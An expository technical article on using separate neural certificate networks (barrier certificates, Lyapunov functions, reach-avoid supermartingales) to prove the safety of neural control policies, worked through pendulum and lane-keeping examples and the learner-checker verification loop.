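# Keeping the certificate network separate from the deployed policy in safety verification

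## Policies, certificates and checkers

A policy is a neural network that controls a machine by turning its current condition into an action, such as a torque or a thrust. A certificate network is a second neural network, used to prove that the policy is safe. It turns the same condition into a single number and, in the basic arrangement, plays no part in controlling the machine. If those numbers satisfy a few inequalities for all the required conditions, a theorem guarantees that the machine under that policy stays out of danger, or that it settles where it should. A separate program, the checker, determines whether the inequalities hold. Engineers can therefore train both networks by methods that guarantee nothing and still obtain a proof. The inequalities come from control theory, and the practice of accepting an answer from an untrusted source when it includes checkable evidence comes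 from computer science.

### A pendulum with a motor

The standard small case is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Its state, meaning the numbers that fix its future once the actions are known, consists of the angle θ from hanging straight down and the angular velocity ω. The action is the motor's torque u. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives the dynamics model, the equation for how the state changes under an action. For a mass m on a rod of length l, with friction b and gravity g, it reads

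ml² × (rate of change of ω) = −mgl sin θ − bω + u.

A policy is any rule that computes u from θ and ω. One of Tedrake's examples is u = 2mgl sin θ. Half of that torque cancels gravity and the other half acts like gravity pointing upward, so the pendulum comes to rest upright. Substituting the rule for u gives the closed loop, an equation with no free input, so the starting state determines all future motion. A neural policy can replace u in the same way, but it has thousands of weights where this rule has one term. Digital controllers work in steps, so Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, write the model as a function f that maps a state x and an action to the next state. Their closed loop is f(x, π(x)), where π is the policy.

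A specification defines what "safe" means. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the example of a "chaser" satellite that must stay close enough to a target to observe it and far enough away not to hit it. The state has six numbers (three for position and three for velocity, all relative to the target), and the action has three, one thrust per direction. A specification for this case defines a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, here those too near the target or too far from it, and requires that no trajectory from a starting state ever reaches an unsafe one, however long it runs.

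### Why test runs do not settle the question

Suppose an engineer simulates the chaser for an hour from each of ten thousand starting states. A single collision would refute the specification, but ten thousand clean runs would not prove it, because infinitely many starting states remain untested and any run could have failed in its second hour. In *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, Zikelic (2025) criticizes testing and sampling on both counts, because their guarantees are soft and apply only to finite horizons.

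Continuity may not be enough to cover the gaps between tested starting states, because small differences can grow quickly over many steps. Suppose one step of a closed loop can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most 1.1. Over 100 steps, this bound allows a factor of nearly 14,000, so two starting positions one millimetre apart could end up about 14 metres apart. Real trajectories often diverge much less, but we can't assume this in a proof that relies on the bound.

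We also usually cannot find the answer by solving the equations. Even without friction or a motor, as Tedrake points out, the pendulum's motion involves elliptic integrals, and with friction there is in practice no closed-form solution.

### Energy as a certificate

Yet everyone knows what a pendulum with friction does, and the reason is energy. With the motor off, the total energy is

E = ½ml²ω² − mgl cos θ,

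motion plus height. Tedrake differentiates it and finds that it changes at the rate −bω², which is never positive. Friction can only drain energy. That one line says a good deal about the pendulum's entire future without tracing any trajectory.

The energy E can also be used to prove a safety specification. Let the unsafe states be those in which the rod is horizontal or higher. In these states the height and motion terms are both zero or more, so E is at least zero. A pendulum that starts below the horizontal with negative energy can't reach them, because it never gains energy. For one kilogram on a one-metre rod, this means the rod will never become level if the pendulum is pushed from the bottom at less than about 4.4 metres per second.

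Functions that generalise energy in this way are certificates. The two most common kinds in control differ in what they establish. A Lyapunov function shows that the system settles at a resting point, and a barrier certificate shows that it stays out of an unsafe region. (Settling is the harder claim for the pendulum, since its energy momentarily stops falling each time the swing reverses, and the proof needs an extra step to deal with those instants.)

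Richards and colleagues note that it is enough to confirm that one step lowers the certificate's value from every state in the region of interest, without following the value along whole trajectories as simulation would. The same condition then applies at the state where the step ends, and so on without limit. The check must still cover infinitely many states, but it involves only one application of a known function, so the stretching factor is applied once instead of a hundred times.

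With the motor on, the energy E changes at the rate uω − bω², which a torque in the direction of motion can make positive. E therefore remains a valid certificate for any policy that only brakes, but it is useless for the policy that stands the pendulum upright. That policy's torque, u = 2mgl sin θ, in effect reverses gravity, so its certificate needs the opposite sign on the height term. The resulting function, ½ml²ω² + mgl cos θ, again falls at the rate bω². A certificate is evidence about one closed loop, so anyone who replaces the policy has to establish the inequalities again, even though the pendulum is the same.

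Here both functions came from physics. For a neural policy with thousands of weights, a physical quantity seldom falls at every step, so someone has to search for a function that does. The search doesn't have to be rigorous, provided the function it finds is then checked rigorously.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

Computer scientists had worked out that division of labour for ordinary software. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) consider a user who gives a program an input x, receives an output y, and cannot tell whether a bug has corrupted it. A certifying algorithm returns a witness w along with y. A second, much simpler program, the checker, takes x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x.

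Their first example is a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. The problem is to decide whether every point can be painted red or green so that each edge joins a red point to a green one. A bare "yes" or "no" gives the user nothing to check. A certifying program supports a "yes" with the colouring and a "no" with an odd cycle, which is a round trip along an odd number of edges. The smallest odd cycle is a triangle. If one corner is red and the next is green, the third is joined to both, so neither colour works for it. The same problem arises on any odd cycle, because alternating the colours around it leaves the first and last points, which are joined, with the same colour.

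Finding the witness takes a little work. The program paints one point red, its neighbours green, their unpainted neighbours red and so on, recording which point each one got its colour from. It then inspects every edge. If the two ends of an edge have the same colour, the program traces the recorded points back from both ends until the paths meet, and the two paths plus that edge form the odd cycle. Checking the witness takes almost no work, since the checker only has to compare the colours at the ends of each edge, or follow the cycle and count its edges.

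The user only has to understand that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. The converse theorem, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, matters to the designer of the algorithm, who wants a witness to exist in every case. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checker is not enough and that the user must also understand why the witness proves the answer. They also note that a rejection can mean either that the output is wrong or that the output is right and only the witness is faulty.

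Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher came to see certifying algorithms as a design principle for software libraries after a bug turned up in their own library, LEDA. The bug was in a routine that tests whether a graph can be drawn without crossings. It is often feasible to prove a checker correct even when the program it checks is too complicated to prove correct.

This translates directly to control. The input is the dynamics model, the policy and the specification; the output is the claim that the closed loop meets the specification; and the witness is the certificate. A rejected certificate likewise leaves the policy's safety undecided, since a better certificate may exist. The analogy is weakest for the checker. A graph has finitely many edges to check, but a pendulum has a continuum of states, and a program that decides whether an inequality holds over all of them for two neural networks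 at once is much more complex than a few obvious lines of code.

A second ancestor is a scheme for running code from untrusted sources. Necula and Lee introduced it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) to let an operating system run an untrusted binary inside its kernel, and Necula developed it further in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The host publishes its safety rules, and the supplier ships the program with a formal proof that it obeys them. The host validates the proof once and can then run the code repeatedly without further checks. (Necula calls the published rules a "safety policy", but in control terms they are a specification, not a policy that picks actions.) The host has to trust the soundness of its rules and its own short validator, but not the supplier. A cryptographic signature, by contrast, shows only who made the code, and even a trustworthy supplier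 can make mistakes.

Necula also notes that most tampering with the code or the proof makes validation fail. If an altered pair still passes, the altered code is also safe, because the validator checked that exact pair. The same holds for a policy and its certificate, as long as the checker is run on the exact policy that will be deployed.

### From hand-made functions to networks

Lyapunov's theory is more than a century old, and for most of that time the main obstacle to using it was finding a Lyapunov function. Engineers built one by hand for each system, usually from its physics. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes similar tools that programmers had: a ranking function, which shows that a program terminates because it decreases at every step, and an invariant, which shows that a property still holds after every pass through a loop.

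In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed barrier certificates in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level set separates the unsafe region from every trajectory that begins in the starting set. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, stressed that the method does not require computing the reachable states. It also extended the method to stochastic systems, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. By then, computers could search for certificates automatically, but the leading technique required polynomial dynamics and scaled poorly to many dimensions.

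Dawson and colleagues trace the first proposal to find certificates with neural networks to a 1994 paper by Prokhorov. In 2005 Serpen recast the search as an optimisation problem much like the one used today, and by 2008 Noroozi and co-workers had learned Lyapunov functions for systems of two and three dimensions. The approach saw little use until the deep learning boom. In 2018 Richards and colleagues produced one of the first practical implementations. They took the policy as given and trained a network to certify as large a safe region as possible for a simulated inverted pendulum. A quadratic Lyapunov function can only certify an ellipsoid, whereas the network could adapt to the shape of the true safe region. A year later Chang, Roohi and Gao trained the policy and its Lyapunov certificate together. Later work extended the approach to barrier certificates, random disturbances and fleets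 of more than a thousand vehicles. Progress has been uneven, and in December 2025 Abate still listed scalable methods and well-maintained software among the field's needs.

### The pattern, and four kinds of separation

The design pattern common to this work has three parts: a policy π that maps states to actions, a certificate V that maps states to numbers, and a checker. Zikelic defines a certificate as "a locally checkable witness of correctness". The checker, which many papers call the verifier, takes the dynamics model, the specification, π and V, and either accepts or does not. If the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim, then acceptance implies that the closed loop of the model and π meets the specification.

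The argument does not depend on how the learner, the training procedure, found V. Successful training therefore cannot replace the check. Training penalises violations of the inequalities at sampled states, and Dawson and colleagues warn that zero penalty on all the samples does not guarantee that the certificate is valid.

People who call the certificate "separate" from the policy may mean any of four things, and a system can have one without the others.

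The policy π and the certificate V may be separated by role, with only π choosing actions. Much work in robotics does not keep this separation. In the survey's pendulum example, there is no policy network, and an optimisation routine instead picks the smallest torque that makes the certificate's value fall fast enough. Abate distinguishes certificates by what they prove. One kind shows that a suitable action exists at every state, but a later computation has to find it, while the other kind concerns a particular policy that has already been specified.

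The policy and the certificate are usually separate networks, but the theorem does not require this, and they could share their first few layers. The drawback is that any later update to the shared layers would change the certificate as well as the policy it is evidence about.

In separate training, the policy is finished before the search for a certificate begins, as in the 2018 pendulum work. Zikelic calls this the verification problem, and calls the search for both networks at once the control problem. In joint training, the penalty for violated inequalities also adjusts the policy's weights, which pushes the policy towards behaviour that is easier to prove safe. Chang, Roohi and Gao jointly trained two networks with separate roles and weights, and certified a larger region than they could for a fixed, conventionally designed linear controller.

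Finally, designs differ in whether the certificate is present at run time. If the certificate V has no role in choosing actions, the operator can delete it from the machine once the checker has accepted it, because the closed loop that the proof describes does not contain V. Other designs keep the certificate on board. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, whose test cases are a water-tank pump and a car that obeys stop signs, describes a system in which a high-performance controller runs by default and a simpler baseline controller stands by. The barrier certificate marks out states from which the baseline can keep the system safe. At every time step, the switching logic checks whether the high-performance controller could take the system outside that region before the next decision, and if so, it hands control to the baseline. The certificate computes no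 action, but it helps determine which controller acts, so keeping it on board adds the risk that a corrupted copy could cause an accident.

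## How a certificate network proves something about a policy

For a machine that moves in discrete steps, a barrier certificate has to satisfy three inequalities. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives them for a neural policy π and a dynamics model f, so the closed loop moves from a state x to f(x, π(x)). The certificate is a function B from states to numbers, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

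- Starting condition: B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- Separation condition: B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- One-step condition: B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) at every state that is not unsafe.

Safety follows by induction. The trajectory begins at a starting state, where B is zero or less. Suppose B is zero or less after t steps. By the separation condition, the machine is not in an unsafe state, so the one-step condition applies and the next value of B is at most λ times the current value. Multiplying a number that is zero or less by λ cannot make it positive, so B is still zero or less after t + 1 steps. B therefore never becomes positive, and since it is positive at every unsafe state, the machine never reaches one.

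With λ = 1, the one-step condition forbids any increase in B. A smaller λ relaxes the condition where B is negative, because B may then rise towards zero but not past it. It also tightens the condition where B is positive, because B must then shrink. The induction only uses the condition at states where B is not positive, so the definition requires more than the proof needs. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a different convention, imposing the one-step condition at unsafe states too and defining λ as 1 minus the λ used here.

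The definition also assumes that f never leads out of the set of states under study. If a drone could fly past the edge of the modelled region, the designer would have to treat the edge as unsafe, since the inequalities don't apply beyond it.

The policy π and the dynamics model f appear only in the one-step condition. The other two conditions compare B with the specification, so they don't depend on what the machine does. An engineer who retrains the policy therefore has to prove only the one-step condition again.

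### A vehicle in a lane

Let the state x be a vehicle's sideways offset from the centre of its lane, in metres, and let u be a steering correction. The dynamics model is

next state = 1.2x + u,

so without steering the offset grows by a fifth at each step. The vehicle starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 1. The policy is π(x) = −0.7x, which turns the closed loop into 0.5x. Each step halves the offset.

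The certificate in this example is B(x) = |x| − 0.8, which a very small network computes exactly. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the outputs of one unit given x and another given −x add up to |x|. The output layer then subtracts 0.8.

The starting condition holds because B is at most 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 when |x| ≤ 0.5. The separation condition holds because B is at least 0.2 when |x| ≥ 1. For the one-step condition, choose λ = 0.5. After one step the certificate's value is

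B(0.5x) = 0.5|x| − 0.8,

while the condition allows anything up to

0.5 × B(x) = 0.5|x| − 0.4.

The difference is the margin by which the one-step condition holds, and it is 0.4 at every state. With λ = 1 the margin would be 0.5|x|, which vanishes at the centre of the lane, and with λ = 0 it would fall towards 0.3 near the edge. Only the λ used here guarantees a margin of at least 0.4 at every safe state. A margin can absorb small errors, including those from checking finitely many points or running a slightly different policy.

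With the same B, the one-step condition fails for the policy u = 0, which never steers. At x = 0.8, B is 0. The next state is 0.96, where B is 0.16, and no choice of λ satisfies the condition because λ × 0 is always 0.

In this case the policy really is unsafe. From 0.5 the offset grows to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and then 1.037, which is outside the lane. Yet with λ = 0.5 the one-step condition holds at every state with |x| up to about 0.57, which includes all the starting states, so a check of only those states would have passed the policy.

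A change in the dynamics can also invalidate the certificate. Suppose the vehicle drifts faster than the engineer thought and the true model is 1.8x + u. The closed loop under the original policy is then 1.1x, which moves the vehicle from 0.8 to 0.88, so the condition fails again even though neither network has changed. Like the pendulum's energy, |x| − 0.8 is a valid certificate only for a particular policy, dynamics model and specification.

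Some methods have learned barrier functions without considering a policy. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe work that treats the task as classification, training a function to tell safe states from unsafe ones, and warn that the result may no longer be valid once the policy is taken into account. In the lane example, |x| − 0.8 separates the starting states from the unsafe ones whichever policy is steering. It also shows that some correction keeps the vehicle in its lane, though u = 0 does not. The existence of such a correction is the weaker property that defines a control barrier certificate in *Control Closure Certificates* (2025).

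### Settling as well as staying safe

To show that the machine comes to rest at a state, call it 0, engineers use a Lyapunov function V. In discrete time V must be zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, and at every other state it must satisfy

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x).

Jin and colleagues give the continuous-time version, in which V must have a negative rate of change along the motion. The policy again appears only in that condition.

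Proving convergence takes a little more than induction. V falls at every step and cannot go below zero, so its values approach some limit. If that limit were a positive number c, the trajectory would stay among states where V lies between c and its initial value. If V and the closed loop are continuous and those states form a closed, bounded set on which the inequality holds, then the drop in V per step has a positive minimum over that set. Enough drops of at least that size would push V below zero, which is impossible. So V tends to zero, and the state tends to the resting point.

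Under π(x) = −0.7x, the vehicle has the Lyapunov function V(x) = |x|, since 0.5|x| is smaller than |x| everywhere except at 0. Under u = −2.2x, it has no Lyapunov function, because that policy sends x to −x and the vehicle crosses back and forth over the centre line for ever without settling. However, it never gets further from the centre than it started, and |x| − 0.8 is a valid barrier certificate for it with λ = 1.

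Jin and colleagues object to treating stability as a stand-in for safety, because a safe policy need not be stable. They train a policy together with a barrier function for safety and a separate Lyapunov-like function that shows convergence to a goal region. They test the method on pendulums, cart-poles and drones.

### When the next state is partly random

Suppose a gust w now pushes the vehicle at each step, so the next state under π(x) = −0.7x is 0.5x + w. The gusts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.08. If every possible gust is small, a barrier certificate may still exist, because B can satisfy the one-step condition for all of them. But gusts with the same mean and standard deviation could also be zero except on one step in a hundred, when a gust of 0.8 comes from the left or the right. From x = 0.5, such a gust can carry the vehicle to 1.05. No barrier certificate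 can exist then, because the safety claim it would prove is false.

A reach-avoid supermartingale is a certificate whose value may rise on some steps as long as it falls on average. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for specifications with a target set, an unsafe set and a required probability ρ of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set. In the notation of *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024), the certificate V is a continuous, nonnegative function that satisfies three conditions.

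- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, at every state x outside the target where V(x) < 1/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.9 the threshold 1/(1 − ρ) is 10, and for ρ = 0.99 it is 100.

Let the vehicle's target be |x| ≤ 0.1 and try V(x) = 4x². It is at most 1 when |x| ≤ 0.5 and at least 4 when |x| ≥ 1, and a threshold of 4 corresponds to ρ = 0.75. After one step the expected value of V is 4 times the average of (0.5x + w)². The cross term vanishes because w has mean zero, which leaves

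x² + 4 × 0.08² = x² + 0.0256.

So V falls on average by 3x² − 0.0256. Outside the target, this is more than 0.004, so we can take ε = 0.004. The vehicle therefore has at least a 75 per cent probability of reaching the target before leaving the lane.

The bound is a lower limit, and the true probability of success can be much higher. With the rare gusts, a vehicle starting at 0.5 succeeds more than 99 times in 100. The bound also depends on the certificate. V(x) = 2|x| satisfies the same conditions for the same vehicle, but it only doubles between the edge of the starting set and the edge of the lane, so it proves only that the probability of success is at least 50 per cent.

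### Where the probability comes from

The certificate takes its name from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never more than the present value. For example, a gambler's fortune is a supermartingale if no game favours the gambler.

The proof by Žikelić and colleagues starts by defining a value M that equals V along the trajectory until one of two events fixes it. If the machine reaches the target, M is fixed at 0. If V reaches 1/(1 − ρ) outside the target, M is fixed at 1/(1 − ρ). Until M is fixed, it falls by at least ε per step on average, since 0 and 1/(1 − ρ) are never larger than the values of V they replace. Afterwards it is constant. M is therefore a supermartingale, and it is never negative.

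The next ingredient is a maximal inequality. It bounds the probability that a non-negative supermartingale M ever reaches a level c > 0:

probability that M ever reaches c ≤ (starting value of M)/c.

To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The gambler quits on reaching £c or after n rounds, whichever comes first. No quitting rule can make such games profitable on average, so the gambler leaves with an average of at most £1. That average is at least c times the probability of reaching £c, because the gambler leaves with at least £c in that case and never has less than £0 otherwise. The probability of reaching £c is therefore at most 1/c. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds with no limit on the number of rounds.

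In the control problem, M starts at 1 or less. By the maximal inequality with c = 1/(1 − ρ), the probability that M ever reaches the threshold is at most 1 − ρ. M is at or above the threshold at every unsafe state, so the machine enters the unsafe set before the target with probability at most 1 − ρ.

The constant ε rules out the remaining possibility, that the machine avoids danger but never reaches the target. M starts at 1 or less, decreases by at least ε per step on average and cannot fall below zero, so the expected number of steps before the record stops is at most 1/ε, or 250 for the vehicle. The record therefore stops with probability 1, and it stops at the target with probability at least ρ.

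The proof cannot give a guarantee with probability 1 when there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1 − ρ) is undefined at ρ = 1. If the designer drops the target and sets ε to zero, the maximal inequality alone still bounds the probability of ever entering the unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues note that the resulting certificate is the older stochastic barrier certificate.

A guarantee that the vehicle will reach a target ends when it arrives, and a later gust may blow it out again. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) adds conditions inside the target, with a second pair of levels that bounds the probability of staying there. Its certificates apply to continuous time, which a step-by-step model only approximates.

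High probabilities also make V steep, and steep functions take a lot of computation to check. For ρ = 0.999999, V must climb from 1 to a million between the starting and the unsafe states. Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to climb from 0 to about 13.8, and adjust the condition on the expected value to match. They verified specifications with probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

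### The function is not the supermartingale

A reach-avoid supermartingale, the certificate V, is a fixed function with one value per state. Despite its name, it is not a supermartingale, which is a random process that unfolds in time. Neustroev (2026) draws this distinction in a June seminar talk, *The Treachery of Certificates*. The probability bound is a theorem about the process, and V is "one input among four" needed to build that process. The other three are the dynamics, a filtration (an account of what is known at each moment) and a rule for when to stop.

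The vehicle example shows why the stopping rule matters. At the centre of the lane, V = 4x² is 0, and its expected value after the next gust is 0.0256. V can therefore rise on average inside the target, which the conditions on V allow because they require no decrease once the vehicle has reached it. As a result, the values of V along an unstopped trajectory do not form a supermartingale, and the maximal inequality does not apply to them.

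More than one stopping rule may be valid for the same V. Neustroev gives two. The first stops when V reaches the threshold or the machine reaches the target. The second stops only when the machine enters the target or the unsafe set. Both work under the definition in the talk, which requires V to fall on average everywhere outside those two sets. The second rule may fail under the definition of Badings and colleagues, which doesn't require V to fall at harmless states where it is already above the threshold. If the process continues through those states, V may rise on average.

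A supermartingale must not rise on average *given everything that has happened so far*, whereas the condition on V averages over the next gust alone. The two requirements agree if each gust is independent of the past. Suppose instead that the wind picks a direction at random before the start and then pushes by 0.08 in that direction at every step. Each gust, taken alone, still has mean zero and standard deviation 0.08, so the calculation for 4x² is the same and appears to prove a 75 per cent probability of reaching the target. But a vehicle that starts at 0.5 with the wind pushing it outward drifts down towards 0.16 and never reaches the target. It arrives only if the wind blows the other way, which happens with probability one half. The conclusion is false, even though V is unchanged and every number in the check is right, because after one step the past reveals the direction of the next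 gust.

The maximal inequality also requires that M is never negative, since a gambler with unlimited credit could keep raising the stakes until they won. If a trained network's output falls as low as −1, adding 1 to it everywhere makes the proof valid but weakens the guarantee. A function that was at most 1 at the start and at least 10 on the unsafe set becomes at most 2 and at least 11, so the guarantee drops from 90 to about 82 per cent. Žikelić and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the network a final layer that cannot output negative numbers.

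Neustroev says that even practitioners often confuse the function with the process, and that the method's soundness depends on the step from one to the other. The wind example supports this. The weights of V are not a proof by themselves, so whoever supplies them should also state the stopping rule and the noise model, including how successive disturbances depend on one another.

### What a failed certificate leaves open

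A candidate can fail even when the policy is safe. In the vehicle example, the policy sends x to −x, so a vehicle that starts within half a metre of the centre stays there. Training might produce the slightly off-centre candidate B(x) = |x + 0.2| − 0.75, which is zero or less between −0.95 and 0.55. This candidate satisfies the starting and separation conditions. However, the policy would move a vehicle from x = −0.9, where B is −0.05, to x = 0.9, where B is 0.35. The candidate therefore fails at −0.9, even though a vehicle that starts within half a metre of the centre never reaches that state.

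A poor choice of λ can make even a good certificate fail for a safe policy. The centred candidate |x| − 0.8 succeeds for this policy with λ = 1 but fails with λ = 0.5. At x = 0.9, its value is 0.1 both before and after the step, but the condition allows at most 0.05 after the step.

A candidate that fails the usual condition can sometimes pass a weaker one. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses K-inductive certificates. Such a certificate must be low at the first K states of every trajectory, and whenever it is low at K states in a row, it must also be low at the next. With K = 2 and "low" meaning zero or less, the off-centre candidate passes. If B is low at both x and −x, the vehicle's next position is x again, where B is already low. Zhi and colleagues found that such conditions reduced verification overhead by 25 per cent on average.

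Alavi and colleagues state the standard theorem that a discrete-time system is safe if and only if it has a barrier function, so in principle every safe policy has a certificate. One construction sets B to −1 at every state the machine can reach from the start and to 1 everywhere else, which satisfies all three inequalities with λ = 1. But writing that function down requires computing the reachable states, which barrier certificates were meant to avoid. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, raises the same objection to using the reachable set as evidence of safety.

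The constructed function also jumps between −1 and 1, whereas the usual networks compute continuous functions, and some safe systems have no continuous certificate. For example, if the vehicle never steers, there is no wind, and it starts exactly at x = 0, it stays there for ever and is safe. From any other state, however close to 0, it eventually leaves the lane. The one-step condition then requires B at each of those states to be at least its smallest value on the stretch just past the lane's edge, from 1 to 1.2 on either side, and that value is positive. But B(0) must be zero or less, so B has to jump at 0.

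This vehicle is safe, but the slightest disturbance would make it unsafe. Ratschan's results for continuous time fit the same pattern. Some safe systems have no differentiable barrier certificate, but a policy does have one if the system it controls would stay safe despite a small error in its velocity at every moment, the safe region is bounded, and the starting and unsafe sets do not touch. The theorem does not make this certificate easy to find.

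In practice, the search may also be limited to the wrong kind of function. Zhi and colleagues give the example of a system that has a certificate but no polynomial one. A checker can reject a valid certificate if it tests a stricter condition than the theorem needs, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) criticises earlier methods for this. The search can also run out of time, in which case the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown".

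Showing that a policy is unsafe requires its own evidence. For the vehicle that never steers, the evidence is the run from 0.5 to 1.037, which anyone can check with four multiplications. If a random system must stay safe with a probability of, say, 99 per cent, a single bad run proves little, because the specification allows occasional failures. In that case, Zhi and colleagues search for another certificate, which gives an upper bound on the probability of staying safe. If that bound is below the required probability, the policy does not meet the specification.

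## Finding a certificate and checking it

Most methods find a neural certificate by alternating between two programs, a learner and a checker. The learner trains a network until it satisfies the inequalities at a finite set of sampled states. The checker then looks for a violation anywhere in the state space. If it proves there is none, the certificate is valid and the search ends. Otherwise it returns states where an inequality fails, called counterexamples, and the learner trains again with those states added to its samples.

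### From inequalities to a loss

Training a network requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what the engineer wants. For an inequality a ≤ b, the loss at one state is max(a − b, 0), which is zero where the inequality holds and grows with the size of the violation. The learner adds up these losses over the samples and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

For the vehicle whose policy u = −2.2x sends an offset x to −x, training can correct the off-centre candidate |x + 0.2| − 0.75. Here the 0.2 is a trainable weight a, and λ = 1, so the candidate's value must never rise. If every sample lies to the right of the centre, the loss is zero, because each step from there lowers the value. The checker returns the violation at −0.9, where a step raises the value by 0.4. The loss there is 2a, so training shrinks a towards zero and the candidate becomes |x| − 0.75, which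 is valid.

Some learners change the policy as well as the certificate. The weaker steering rule u = −1.7x sends the vehicle from −0.9 to 0.45, which lowers the off-centre candidate's value from −0.05 to −0.10 and removes the violation without changing a from 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the candidate satisfies all three inequalities for the new policy. But the proof now applies to a policy that steers differently from the engineer's original. Žikelić and colleagues list three uses for their method: learning a policy from scratch, verifying one that must stay fixed, and fine-tuning a trained policy that fails its specification.

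The choice of samples matters in practice. Badings and colleagues draw new random states in every pass and mix them with counterexamples from earlier rounds. They also build a margin into the loss, since a candidate that only just satisfies an inequality at the samples would probably fail between them. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) sample several states near each counterexample, hoping that the network will learn a smooth correction rather than memorise one point. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because correcting one violation can create another elsewhere, so experimenters set a time limit.

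### Solvers for logical formulas

The checker has to cover infinitely many states with a finite computation. One option is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. The engineer gives the solver the negation of the desired inequality, which says that the certificate's next value is too high at some state. If the solver shows that this formula has no solution, the inequality holds at every state. Any solution it finds is a counterexample.

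ReLU networks suit this approach because each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed that choice for every unit, both networks are linear. But there can be a huge number of combinations of choices. The policy that Mandal and colleagues certified has 40 ReLU units and its certificate has 60. The one-step condition uses the policy once and the certificate twice, before and after the step, so the formula contains 160 units and up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. A solver can discard most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on every case.

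Terms such as the pendulum's sin θ require a solver that tolerates small numerical errors. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* uses one called dReal. When dReal reports no solution, this proves that none exists, but a solution it reports may satisfy the constraints only approximately.

### Grids, and why a steep policy costs more

A grid checker tests the inequality at finitely many points and relies on the functions not changing too fast between them. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Ld. Badings and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in each coordinate.

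Let L_π, L_f and L_V be the constants of the policy, the dynamics model and the certificate, and compare a grid point with another state at most τ away. The policy's actions at these two states differ by at most L_π·τ. The dynamics model takes the state and the action together, so its inputs differ by at most τ + L_π·τ, or (L_π+1)·τ. The next states then differ by at most L_f·(L_π+1)·τ, and the certificate's values there by at most Kτ, where

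K = L_V·L_f·(L_π+1).

If the inequality holds at the grid point by a margin of Kτ, with the certificate's lowest nearby value used on the other side, then it holds at every state within τ of that point.

For the vehicle with policy u = −0.7x and certificate |x| − 0.8, the constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so K is 2.04. With λ = 0.5, the margin was 0.4 at every state. The other side of the inequality can fall by a further 0.5τ, so the proof requires 2.54τ ≤ 0.4, and τ can be at most about 0.157. Checking seven evenly spaced points is then enough to prove the condition for every state in the two-metre lane.

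If the policy is instead u = −1.7x, the vehicle still halves its distance from the centre at each step, though it changes sides, so the same certificate works with the same margin. But L_π is now 1.7, K rises to 3.24, and the grid needs ten points. In six dimensions, the same ratio would make the grid about eight times as large. The formula multiplies the worst cases of the separate parts and does not account for the steering cancelling the drift.

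A valid certificate can also have no margin. For u = −2.2x with λ = 1, the value of |x| − 0.8 does not change from one step to the next, so no grid of this kind, however fine, can complete the proof.

### What logarithms save

The certificate's own steepness, L_V, raises the cost in the same way. If the starting and unsafe states are a distance D apart, the conditions on a reach-avoid supermartingale require

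L_V ≥ (1/(1 − ρ) − 1)/D.

For ρ = 0.999999 and D = 1, L_V must be at least 999,999. For the logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues, the minimum is 13.8. However, the condition on the expected value becomes harder to satisfy, because it now averages exponentials, which give large values more weight. They found that the benefit of the lower threshold outweighs this difficulty. In their worked example with ρ = 0.9999, the grid cells can be more than 60 times as wide in each direction, so a two-dimensional grid needs at least 3,600 times fewer cells.

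They also tightened the Lipschitz constants of the networks. Computing the smallest valid constant is intractable, so the usual shortcut multiplies together a bound for each layer. For a small example network, this gives 10. Accounting for how much each hidden neuron can affect the output lowers the bound to 6. Using the fact that a ReLU is half the identity function plus half the absolute value lowers it to 4, the smallest valid constant for this network.

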